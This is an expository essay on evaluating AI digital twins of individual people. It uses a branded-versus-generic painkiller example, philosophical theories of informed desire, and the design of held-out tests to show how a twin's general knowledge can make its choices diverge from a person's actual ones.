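# Testing AI digital twins on decisions that depend on what a person knows

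## What a digital twin is and why a person's knowledge matters

A digital twin of a person is a language model that receives data about that person and is instructed to respond as he or she would. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers build the twin from a general language model, called the *base model*, which retains what it learned in training about subjects such as pharmacology, tax law and the rules of cricket. No single person knows all of that, but the person being modeled knows things that no training text contains, such as what happened the last time she took a certain tablet. When a decision depends on such facts, a twin can reproduce the person's attitudes exactly and still choose differently from her.

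Researchers use the word "twin" in broader and narrower senses. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models conditioned on data from an individual or from a whole population. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reserves it for a model that uses one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would. The paper contrasts this with a model that receives only a few demographic traits and represents a segment of people. The narrow sense is the useful one for questions about knowledge, because a researcher can find out whether a real person knows a given fact, whereas a segment has only a share of members who know it.

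### Building a twin

The usual method leaves the base model unchanged and puts the personal data into the prompt, the text the model receives before the question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed each participant for two hours, producing a transcript of about 6,500 words, and also collected survey answers. They put the transcript, the answers or both into the prompt and instructed the model to imitate the person. Versions with less personal data used only demographic attributes or a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves.

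*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) builds digital twins from questionnaires. Its software merges the survey file with each participant's raw responses to produce a prompt that lists, in order, the questions the participant saw, the options and the answers. The prompts in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) contain about 128,000 characters per person. They include the participant's opinions and also their past choices about whether they would buy each of 40 products at a stated price. The accompanying instruction can be short. One reproduced in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and tells the model to use the raw answers "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

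The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer can fine-tune a model on one person's writing if there is enough of it, but more often the training data come from many people. Park and colleagues fine-tune a model on the records and answers of other participants, then give it the data of the person whose answers they want to predict. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on ten million choices from psychology experiments. A developer can use a model like this instead of an ordinary base model and then add the individual's data.

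### Research subjects and proxies

Twins have two main uses. The first is as simulated research subjects, in place of people a scientist or company would otherwise have to recruit. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define such simulations as language modelling that generates data researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects. Typical applications are piloting a questionnaire, making a first guess at how people will react to a sudden event, and developing products.

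Twins used as proxies decide or speak on someone's behalf. Habermolt, a public platform that Low and colleagues run, gives each user an agent that interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. While the user is away, the agent checks the open debates at set intervals, joins those it has enough material for, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks others' proposals. The user can correct the result afterwards. In medicine, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes fine-tuning a model on a patient's own texts to help predict, when the patient can no longer say, which treatment they would have wanted. The proposal is theoretical. A follow-up, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, likens the proposed system to a "digital psychological twin". Peng and colleagues suggest that a twin might also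 negotiate, work and date on its owner's behalf.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) offers a formal standard for proxies, under which the representative should behave so that the decision process reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person. This standard is open to dispute when the person is missing a fact. A company that wants to know what shoppers do at the shelf needs their ignorance included, but someone who sends a proxy to do the shopping may well want it left out. Toubia and colleagues similarly ask whether twins should be "improved" humans or should copy people's knowledge gaps too, and the answer determines what counts as a correct prediction.

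### What a person wants and what a person believes

Two things go into a choice: how much the person values the possible outcomes, and how likely she thinks each outcome is. The standard model of decision theory keeps them apart. A person with information *I* picks the option with the highest expected utility:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid I)\; u(a, s)$$

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a way the world might be, *P(s | I)* is the probability the person gives to *s* based on her information *I*, and *u(a, s)* is how good the result is for her if she picks *a* and *s* is true. Her attitudes and values are part of *u*, while her knowledge, ignorance and errors are part of *I*. A twin may share a person's *u* but combine it with a different *I*. Real people do not calculate like this, and they depart from the formula for reasons other than missing facts, but it is good enough to distinguish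 a twin's mistakes about *u* from its mistakes about *I*.

Some AI representatives already use a rule of this form. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well off a simulated voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no". They total the scores for each option over several future periods and cast the vote for the option with the higher total. The voter's profile shapes the scores, so the *u* in the formula is meant to be the voter's. But the language model forecasts what each policy would do, which makes the *I* largely the model's.

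### Dana and the painkiller

Dana has a headache and wants to save money. She finds two boxes on the shelf, a branded painkiller at 9 dollars and the store brand at 3. Both contain the same dose of the same active ingredient, but Dana does not know this and buys the branded one. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, by Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, studies this common situation for headache remedies and attributes much of the extra spending to shoppers' lack of knowledge. The three-to-one price ratio in the example is based on *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), a summary of that study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

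Suppose relief from the headache is worth 20 dollars to Dana, and she thinks the branded tablet has a 90 percent chance of working and the store brand 50 percent. The branded box then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 9 = 9 dollars and the store brand 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7 dollars, so she buys the branded box. A twin with exactly her thrift and wish for relief, but with the base model's knowledge that the contents are equivalent, gives both tablets a 90 percent chance. The store brand's expected value is then 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 dollars, so the twin buys the store brand.

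Dana's *actual choice* is the one she makes with the knowledge she has at the time, here the brand. Her *informed choice* is the one she would make if she knew the relevant facts and kept her own values, here the store brand. A decision is *knowledge-dependent* if learning a named fact can change the person's choice. One person facing one decision is a *divergent case* if the actual and informed choices differ. Dana at the shelf is a divergent case, and her twin has given her informed choice.

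A person can also know something that her twin lacks. Suppose that Dana does know about the ingredient, but the store brand's tablets once made her ill, perhaps because of something in the coating. She puts the chance of a repeat at 30 percent and would pay 40 dollars to avoid it. That takes 12 dollars off the store brand, which falls from 15 to 3, so she buys the branded box. She never mentioned the illness in her interview, so the twin lacks this information and picks the store brand again.

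| Who chooses, and on what information | Branded box | Store brand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, unaware that the ingredient is the same | 9 | 7 | Branded |
| Twin, with the base model's knowledge of the ingredient | 9 | 15 | Store brand |
| Dana, aware of the ingredient and of her earlier illness | 9 | 3 | Branded |
| Twin, without the illness | 9 | 15 | Store brand |

The two errors look identical from outside, because in both cases Dana takes the brand and the twin does not. They need opposite repairs, since one twin has a fact too many and the other has one too few. They also differ in severity. The twin with the extra fact at least predicts what Dana would choose if someone told her about the ingredient. The twin that lacks her history gets both her actual and her informed choice wrong, and if it shopped for her, it might buy something that makes her sick.

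*I* also includes false beliefs. For example, Dana might mistakenly believe that store brands contain half the dose. Her *knowledge profile* is a measured record of which relevant facts she knows, which she does not know and which she gets wrong. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) assigns simulated schoolchildren profiles of mastered knowledge and misconceptions. A digital twin's profile cannot be invented like this, because it has to match a real person.

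People seldom report their values and beliefs separately. If Dana tells an interviewer "I prefer the branded one", she is stating a conclusion that already depends on her belief about the store brand. The *u* in the formula concerns relief, money and illness, and her liking for a particular box may simply result from combining those values with her beliefs. But some shoppers enjoy the familiar packaging and would pay for it even with full knowledge of the ingredient, so their decision is not knowledge-dependent with respect to that fact. Both kinds of shopper can have the same purchase history. A twin whose prompt lists Dana's past purchases may therefore predict "branded" correctly by treating her as someone who loves the brand, and then be wrong once she reads the label.

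### Why data about attitudes leave the base model's knowledge in place

More data about Dana would not solve the problem, because the fact about the ingredient is stored in the base model's weights, and changing the prompt does not remove it. Video games with AI characters have an easier version of this problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies systems whose prompt lists events that the character cannot see or hear. A designer can delete those events before the model receives them.

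Peng and colleagues propose treating the base model as a prior, a starting guess about how anyone would answer, which personal data then shift towards the individual. But evidence only shifts the guess on matters it bears on. Two hours of conversation about household budgets reveal a lot about Dana's *u* and next to nothing about whether she has ever compared the backs of two boxes. In the example, more data even make the prediction worse, because the more accurately the twin captures how much she minds spending the extra 6 dollars, the more strongly it predicts that she will choose the store brand.

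Some twin data do concern knowledge. For instance, the questionnaires of Toubia and colleagues include tests of financial literacy and numeracy. But a test score gives only a general level and doesn't show whether Dana knows a specific fact about a specific product.

A language model can write in the voice of someone uninformed, because its training text comes from many speakers with different beliefs and goals, as Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. But the prompt has to indicate which speaker to continue, and they stress that any short description of traits leaves the individual massively underspecified. For example, "Thrifty, 52, two children" fits both shoppers who know about the ingredient and shoppers who do not. Fine-tuning on attitude data leaves the same gap, since few of the training examples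 would penalise the model for using a fact the person doesn't know. The commercial purpose of the base models also works against simulating ignorance, because assistants tend to benefit from an accurate picture of the world, as Anthis and colleagues remark.

A developer also would not want to remove the model's general knowledge altogether, because a twin depends on it to make inferences about the person. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and therefore no workplace supervisor, and so answer a survey question that the interview never covered. The twin has to use knowledge of the world to work out what Dana would do, while keeping the parts she doesn't know out of her decision. When facts that the person does not know influence the twin's answer, this is called *knowledge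 leakage*, and experimenters can measure it.

### Why an attitude survey rarely reveals the problem

Researchers often check twins against surveys, and many survey questions ask about attitudes. If Dana is asked how important saving money is to her, she ticks "very important", and so does a good twin. Neither answer requires any belief about painkillers, so the twin could match her on a hundred such questions and still choose a different painkiller. Park and colleagues call the use of surveys to predict attitudes "like predicting like". That similarity is a reason the predictions may work well, but it also means their success is little evidence of how well a twin predicts decisions that depend on facts.

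Some attitude questions also involve beliefs. Confidence in the medicines regulator, for example, depends partly on what a person thinks the regulator does. But it is hard to detect when a twin's rating draws on knowledge the person lacks. In a quiz, the twin would get too many answers right. A rating has no correct answer that would reveal the problem, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*. If Dana rates the appeal of a store-brand painkiller at 3 out of 7 and her twin rates it at 5, the researcher can't tell from the two-point error whether the twin misjudged her taste or used a fact about the ingredient that she doesn't know.

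Questions about purchases are more likely to reveal a surplus fact, but only if the person lacks it, the base model has it, and it would change the choice. In the example, Dana switches to the store brand once she gives it more than a 60 percent chance of working. If she had started at 70 percent, she would have bought it without knowing about the ingredient, and the twin's extra knowledge would not have changed the result. General-purpose questionnaires aren't written with these conditions in mind, so they meet all of them only by luck.

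## Choosing the target: the person's actual choice or their informed choice

Anyone who scores a digital twin on a decision that depends on what a person knows must first decide whether the target is the person's actual choice or the one they would make if informed. For example, if Dana buys the name brand but would buy the store brand after reading both labels, a twin that picks the store brand is wrong about her actual choice but right about her informed one.

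### Four possible results

A prediction can match both the person's actual choice and their informed choice, only the actual one, only the informed one, or neither. All four outcomes can occur when people choose a painkiller in a shop.

| Situation | Dana's actual choice | Dana's informed choice | Twin's prediction | The twin matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana already gives the store brand a 70 percent chance of working | Store brand | Store brand | Store brand | Both |
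| Dana does not know about the ingredient; the twin takes her for a lover of the brand | Branded | Store brand | Branded | Only the actual choice |
| Dana does not know about the ingredient; the twin uses the fact | Branded | Store brand | Store brand | Only the informed choice |
| Dana knows about the ingredient and remembers her illness; the twin lacks the illness | Branded | Branded | Store brand | Neither |

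If Dana's two choices coincide, the target makes no difference to the score. It matters only in divergent cases, and there a twin faces a strict limit. With two options on the shelf, the actual choice takes one and the informed choice takes the other, so whatever the twin picks matches exactly one of them. If it matches the actual choice in *k* out of *n* divergent cases, it matches the informed choice in the remaining *n − k*:

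$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n-k}{n} = 1$$

A twin that scores 25 percent against actual choices in these cases scores 75 percent against informed ones, and raising either score lowers the other by the same amount. If there is a third option, such as a herbal remedy, the twin can miss both targets, so the two scores can add up to less than 100 percent. The limit of 100 percent applies when the tester scores one answer against both targets. A developer can also ask the twin two questions, what Dana will buy and what she would buy if she knew about the ingredient, and a good twin could get both right.

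### The case for the actual choice

A retailer deciding how many boxes to order needs to know what shoppers will buy. Suppose that 1,000 shoppers share Dana's values, and 700 of them buy the branded box because they do not know about the ingredient. A thousand twins that all use the base model's knowledge would predict no branded sales. A retailer who relied on them would order 700 too many store-brand boxes and leave 700 customers without the box they wanted.

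A social scientist may be studying people's ignorance itself. For example, a researcher who wants to understand why families fail to claim a benefit they are entitled to learns nothing from twins that draw on the eligibility rules and claim it.

The actual choice also has the practical advantage that a tester can observe it. A receipt or an application form records what the person did, regardless of what the tester thinks Dana ought to buy. An informed choice that she has not made is a counterfactual, so the tester has to estimate it indirectly, for example by telling some participants the fact and comparing their choices with those of participants who were not told. This is probably one reason why most existing tests use the person's present views as the target. Fulay and colleagues note that researchers typically score AI representatives against people's expressed preferences, such as survey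 answers. An expressed preference can differ from an actual choice, since a shopper can name one box in a survey and then take the other, but she draws on the same knowledge for both.

A test that targets the person's actual choice must specify when the choice is made, because what the person knows can change. If Dana reads the labels on Tuesday, she may buy different things on Monday and Wednesday even though her values haven't changed.

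### The case for the informed choice

A proxy that copies Dana's mistake spends 6 dollars of her money on nothing she cares about. Other mistakes do more harm. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage will fail. Sobel also imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, although he would love it. A proxy that carried out the woman's wish, or that never ordered the pineapple, would accurately copy the person's choice but serve that person badly.

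The philosopher David Enoch asks what justifies correcting a person's desires if those desires are supposed to determine what is good for her. He compares the correction to maintaining a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right, and charging the battery could not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, people who prefer informed desires seem to already have an independent standard of the good in mind.

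Sobel replies that information gives the person an accurate idea of the option she is choosing, and that this is reason enough to prefer the informed desire. He gives the example of an ice cream tasting, where a careful organizer has the tasters cleanse their palates and varies the order of the flavors so that they learn what each one is like. The organizer can do this without a view about which flavor should win. The example suggests that a tester of twins should fix the list of relevant facts before finding out how they affect the choice. Otherwise the tester can easily come to count a choice as informed only because they agree with it.

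The informed choice is a riskier target for a proxy than it seems in the shelf example. The proxy may have its facts wrong, and even if it has them right, Dana may resent having her actual choice replaced. If she can be reached, the proxy can tell her that the two boxes contain the same ingredient and let her choose, so that her actual choice is an informed one. Choosing the target is harder when nobody can ask her.

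### What a person would want with full information

Philosophers have developed the idea of an informed choice into a theory of what is good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it survives criticism by logic and the relevant available facts. In his test, which he calls "cognitive psychotherapy", the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without appealing to values, to see whether the desire persists. Dana would picture the two identical lists of ingredients each time she reached for the branded box. Her desire for it should fade if she wants it only for its effect, but survive if she enjoys the familiar packaging for its own sake.

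*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Railton sums up a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but on balance would want Lonnie to want them.

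On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, including his dehydration, his existing tastes and how the available drinks would affect him. Lonnie-Plus knows all these facts, but his opinion isn't what makes the liquids good for Lonnie. Likewise, Dana's earlier illness is one of the facts that matter, so a twin that has read every pharmacology textbook but lacks the memory of that illness is still a poor stand-in for Dana-Plus.

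Railton also accepts that people can have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. He prefers to criticise those things on moral or aesthetic grounds instead of denying that they are good for the person. A twin that aims at the informed choice likewise should not improve Dana's character.

### Objections to full information

Problems arise when the facts include what it is like to live a certain way. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument as a series of alternatives. A description of a life may leave out something that only living it reveals, so the informed self has to live every life it compares. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, it eventually knows too much to experience the next life as an ordinary person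 would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it can judge each from the inside, but its judgements at different times may conflict, and it is unclear how to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes a related remark by Sobel that the limitations the theory removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that its wishes must matter to the person it advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this affects her friends, and so may want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what such a different person wants.

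Rosati also doubts that the idea of the advisor is coherent. For example, someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person. As Norlin puts the argument, an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no independent personality with which to prefer one to the other.

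Railton's theory predates both critics but already answers part of their criticism. He asks what A+ would want for A, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because informing A may have given A+ quite different interests. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates the difference with an uneducated laborer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self would like to spend the evening on mathematics, but this has little bearing on what is good for the laborer. When advising the laborer, the informed self can take into account that the laborer would get nothing out of it.

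Shemmer points out that the adviser must convert his own desires into suitable desires for the actual person, and that Railton gives no standard for doing this. For example, an informed self with a trained palate wants expensive wine but sees that the actual person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. That judgment already relies on an idea of what is good for the person, which the theory was meant to explain. Adding that the adviser is benevolent is circular for the same reason. A+ also still lacks a standpoint from which to compare the lives, which he must do before he can recommend one.

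Critics disagree about how much this damages the theory. Shemmer accepts the standpoint objection against the theory as it is usually stated. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an Ideal Advisor is hard to imagine but does not prove that one is impossible. Gwern identifies a hidden premise, that the informed self must never make an error, without which rough comparisons between lives would be enough. Sobel defended the use of informed desires in 2009, although a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers his 1994 paper the most serious objection in thirty years to the family of theories he supports.

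Testers of digital twins can avoid most of this dispute because they seldom need *full* information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments do not apply to theories that require less information, and Murphy suggests that a more modest requirement might also avoid Sobel's criticisms. Railton remarks in a footnote that people seem to have fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change after a limited change in belief. Dana needs to read only one line on the back of a box to make an informed choice, and reading it does not make her a different person. The decision to enter a monastery is a much worse test item because nobody can give a participant the relevant knowledge in writing.

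A limited set of facts also needs a cut-off date. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that a person's good becomes implausibly relative if the relevant information is limited to the science of her own day. This is a serious objection to a theory of the good, but it does not undermine a test as long as the tester records which facts count and when they were available.

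Even some small facts make a person's informed choice hard to identify. Suppose a shopper who buys cheap chicken watches a film about how the birds live and stops buying it. She may have learned something relevant to a concern for animals she already had, or the film may have given her a new concern. Her new choice is her informed choice only in the first case, because in the second her values have changed. We can't tell which happened from her purchases alone. Railton similarly warns that giving people the information they need to find out their interests may disturb the psychology one wants to observe.

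### Deciding for a patient

Doctors and courts dealt with proxy decisions long before language models existed. Under the *substituted judgement* standard, someone deciding for an incapacitated patient must choose as the patient would have. Under the *best-interests* standard, they must choose what is best for the patient, which may differ from what the patient would have chosen.

Substituted judgement does not specify how much the imagined patient knows. Suppose Dana once told her brother that she never wanted to be on a ventilator, because she believed that nobody comes off one alive. Years later she is unconscious with pneumonia, and her doctors expect her to need a ventilator for a few days. Her brother can repeat what she said, or he can work out what she would say if she were awake and had just spoken to the doctors, which keeps her values and corrects her mistake. The second approach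 fits substituted judgement better, since a patient able to decide would normally hear the prognosis first. But if she had refused ventilators on religious grounds, knowing how they work, there would be no mistake to correct, and a brother who consented anyway would be replacing her values with his own.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had fifteen adults aged 40 and over train a GPT-4o agent to make resuscitation decisions on their behalf. They went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. Participants and agent agreed 86.7 percent of the time. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The comparison favors the agent, because the participants had just trained it and were there to answer, while human proxies often have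 to apply old conversations to a situation nobody foresaw. More importantly for the choice of target, agreement with a stated wish does not show what beliefs the wish rests on. If someone who greatly overestimates how often resuscitation succeeds asks for it, and the agent chooses it too, that counts as a success.

Sim and colleagues report that people often complete a written care plan once and rarely revise it, so the plan may also preserve a belief that the patient later gave up. In the country where they ran the study, neither the plan nor a legally appointed proxy binds doctors in decisions about resuscitation, and doctors must consider the patient's best interests. Even if an AI proxy there predicted a patient's informed choice perfectly, that prediction might not determine whether doctors resuscitate.

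### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar debate about elected representatives. A *delegate* acts as the voters would, while a *trustee* follows their own judgement of what is best. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, in which he argued that a representative owes voters his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Fulay and colleagues apply the distinction to AI representatives and connect delegates with models that simply imitate people's past choices.

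Dana's delegate buys the branded box. Her trustee would presumably buy the store brand, but might instead decide that she should rest and buy nothing, or that she worries too much about money. A trustee can judge Dana's values as well as her beliefs. The informed choice keeps her values and corrects her beliefs, so it gives a proxy less freedom than Burke claimed for himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), which Fulay and colleagues also discuss, goes beyond the informed choice in another way. It allows the values themselves to change, to those people would hold if they were better informed, were more rational and had more time to think.

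The difference matters because a language model asked to act in someone's interest needs a source for its idea of that interest. Shemmer found this gap in Railton's theory, and in a twin the base model's own leanings can fill it. When Fulay and colleagues had models vote on behalf of invented citizens, trustee prompts that emphasised the long term moved votes on contested policies towards the models' default positions. A tester who scores a proxy against the informed choice should therefore count it as an error when the proxy gets the facts right but applies its own priorities instead of the person's.

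### Missing facts, disputed facts and mistakes in reasoning

The informed choice is only as definite as the facts it depends on. Anyone can check on the box that two tablets contain the same dose of the same ingredient, but competent economists may disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment in a particular region. If a voter predicts job losses and her twin does not, the difference is one of opinion, and the voter isn't missing a fact. A tester who treats the twin's prediction as knowledge wrongly counts the voter's disagreement as an error.

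Fulay and colleagues separate five policy topics on which experts largely agree, including water fluoridation and the safety of genetically modified food, from contested ones such as the minimum wage. They caution that a consensus can change. Even a firm consensus about facts does not determine how an informed person will vote. A voter can accept everything economists believe about the benefits of free trade and still want a tariff, because she cares more about the steelworks in her town than about cheaper imports. So the tester should correct only the factual belief and let the voter decide how to vote.

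When the facts are disputed, a tester can still define a narrower target by stating exactly what the person would know. For example, the target could be what Dana would choose after reading a particular two-page summary of the evidence on both sides of the minimum wage debate. A tester can't use what Dana would choose if she knew the truth about the minimum wage, because nobody can supply that truth.

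Mistakes in reasoning also need separate treatment. Suppose Dana wants the lower price per tablet and is choosing between a box of 16 tablets for $4 and a box of 24 identical tablets for $5.40. The small box costs 25 cents per tablet and the large one 22.5 cents. Dana reads all four numbers correctly but gets the division wrong and buys the small box. She had all the information she needed to work out the right answer. A twin that divides correctly picks the large box, and in the results this looks just like knowledge leakage.

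Railton's A+ would catch this mistake, because A+ is free of faults in reasoning as well as ignorance. Brandt partly separates the two. He calls an action objectively rational if it takes account of all available relevant information, and subjectively rational if it relies on the beliefs the person's own evidence supports. Hubin, in *Irrational Desires*, likewise describes a "fully subjective" evaluation, which judges an action by the person's own wants and beliefs. By that standard, Dana was sensible to buy the branded painkiller but not to buy the small box.

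For testing, a person's informed choice is the one they would make if they were given the missing facts and nothing else about them changed. Dana is still bad at division after she reads the label. Missing facts can be hard to separate from reasoning errors, because a shop that prints the price per tablet on the shelf lets her read a result she would otherwise have to calculate. A workable convention is to call something a missing fact only if the person could not derive it from what she already knows, and to record errors of derivation separately. Otherwise a developer may try to remove knowledge from a twin when the twin should only be made worse at arithmetic.

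### Matching the target to the use

The right target depends on how the twin's answer will be used. If someone will use it to predict or explain what people do, the tester should score it against the actual choice. If someone will carry it out on the person's behalf, the informed choice is the better target, as long as the facts are settled and the person has agreed to this kind of help. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users explicitly when a system takes on even part of a trustee's role. Without the person's agreement, a twin acting as their proxy should follow their actual choice or ask them.

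| Use of the twin | Main target | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales or benefit claims | Actual choice | Record the date, because knowledge changes |
| Piloting a questionnaire | Actual choice | Give the twin no facts that respondents will not have |
| Estimating the effect of a new label | Actual choice before, informed choice after | Allow for people who never read the label |
| Shopping for someone | Informed choice | Tell the person about the fact if possible |
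| Helping to decide for an incapacitated patient | Informed choice | Keep the patient's values, including unusual ones |
| Stating an opinion in someone's name | Actual opinion | Offer new facts to the person before changing anything |

When a digital twin states a person's opinion, it should be tested against the person's actual opinion rather than their informed one, even though the twin is acting as a proxy. When a platform such as Habermolt publishes a statement under a user's name, other people take it as what that user thinks now.

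Whichever target comes first, a tester who can measure both should report both. Let *d* be the share of divergent cases in a test with two options per decision. Let *c* be the twin's accuracy in all other cases, and *p* the share of divergent cases in which it matches the actual choice. The two overall accuracies are then

$$A_{\text{actual}} = (1-d)\,c + d\,p \qquad A_{\text{informed}} = (1-d)\,c + d\,(1-p)$$

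Two invented twins, each tested on 100 decisions of which 20 are divergent, show what a single score can hide.

| | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the 80 cases where both choices coincide | 72 | 62 |
| Matches the actual choice in the 20 divergent cases | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy against actual choices | 77% | 77% |
| Accuracy against informed choices | 87% | 67% |

The twins tie when scored only against actual choices, but twin A is 20 points better as a shopping proxy. A reader who knows *d* can also calculate *c* and *p* from the two accuracies, and find that A is right in 90 percent of the ordinary cases and B in 77.5 percent.

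The tie would also mislead a forecaster. Both twins make 23 errors about actual choices, but 15 of A's involve people who lack a relevant fact. If that fact always favors the store brand, all 15 errors are in the same direction, so they will not cancel out when the forecaster adds up the sales.

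## Holding out decisions the twin has not seen

A twin's accuracy in matching either the actual or the informed choice means little if the twin could look up the answer. Testers therefore use *held-out decisions*, whose answers the developer did not use to build or tune the twin. If Dana has answered 100 questions, the developer might put 80 of her answers into the prompt and ask the twin to predict the other 20. The tester's choice of which decisions to hold out affects how much a good score shows.

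| Held out | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | Dana's choice of painkiller, while her choices of other medicines stay in the prompt | The twin can fill a gap among similar answers |
| A whole family of tasks | All of Dana's purchases, so that only her attitudes and background remain | The twin can predict a kind of decision it has never seen her make |
| Later dates | Everything Dana does after 1 January | The twin still works when her circumstances have changed |
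| Other people's answers to the target question | Every shopper's choice between the two boxes | The twin does not depend on knowing what most people choose |

### Near-duplicate questions

Kinzinger and Hartmann held out individual questions from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. After removing near-duplicates, they randomly assigned 728 questions to the twins' data and 183 to the test. Their best twins scored 78.8 percent on 500 participants, with partial credit for close answers on a scale. Many of the questions have a common answer that is easy to guess. One model that scored 76.2 percent with the full personal data still scored 65 to 66 percent with none.

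Suppose Dana's prompt contains the question "Which headache tablets do you usually buy?" with the answer "the branded ones", and the held-out question asks which of two boxes she would take off the shelf. The twin can answer this near-duplicate by repeating her earlier answer, without understanding why she buys branded tablets.

Even a few test questions that nearly duplicate information in the prompt can noticeably inflate a twin's score. If a twin correctly answers 95 percent of 20 near-duplicates and 65 percent of 80 other questions, it scores 71 percent overall, but 65 percent is the better estimate of its accuracy on a new decision. A question can be a near-duplicate without sharing any wording with the prompt. For example, if the prompt says Dana rents her flat, she almost certainly doesn't pay a mortgage on it.

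As a check, the tester can write a simple program that finds the question in the twin's data most similar to the test question and copies its answer. If the program does almost as well as the twin, the test mostly measures retrieval. The tester can also delete the closest question from the twin's data and see whether the twin's prediction changes.

Random splits are especially prone to this problem because questions on the same topic end up on both sides. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's split, housing and household equipment made up 15 percent of the questions in the twins' data and 16 percent of those in the test. This overlap may partly explain why their twins' answers correlated with people's at up to 0.59, compared with about 0.20 in a 19-study test of twins from a US panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest instead that the German questions reveal more about individuals. Holding out all the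 housing questions together would help separate the two explanations.

### Twin-2K-500

The US panel is Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues collected to build and test digital twins. They recruited a sample representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. In early 2025, 2,058 people completed all four waves, each spending about two hours and 25 minutes in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, along with 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgement and a pricing study with 40 yes-or-no purchase decisions.

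The researchers held out all the bias experiments and the pricing study, a total of 88 questions in 17 tasks. The fourth wave, two weeks after the third, repeated these tasks with each participant in the same experimental condition. Each person therefore has three files: the data for the twin, the held-out answers and the repeated answers. The third file serves only to measure how consistent people are.

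For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of matching answers. For numerical ones it is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of possible answers}}$$

The twins, built on GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 71.7 percent accuracy across the 17 tasks, compared with 59.2 percent for random guessing. By the same measure, people matched their own earlier answers 81.7 percent of the time. The twins' normalized accuracy, which is their accuracy divided by this test-retest agreement, was 88 percent. Accuracy stayed between 67.9 and 71.9 percent when the model, data format or instructions changed.

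The averages hide large differences between tasks. Eleven experiments compared groups of people given different versions of a question. Human participants reproduced the published result in 10 of them, and the twins fully reproduced 5 of those 10. The twins also matched the human results in 2 of the 5 experiments that compared each person's own answers, so overall they reproduced about half of the effects.

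One failure was clearly due to what the twins knew. In a test of anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen, participants estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10 percent of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8 percent of the twins, and the anchor had no effect on the twins. The twins did show anchoring when they estimated the height of the tallest redwood tree.

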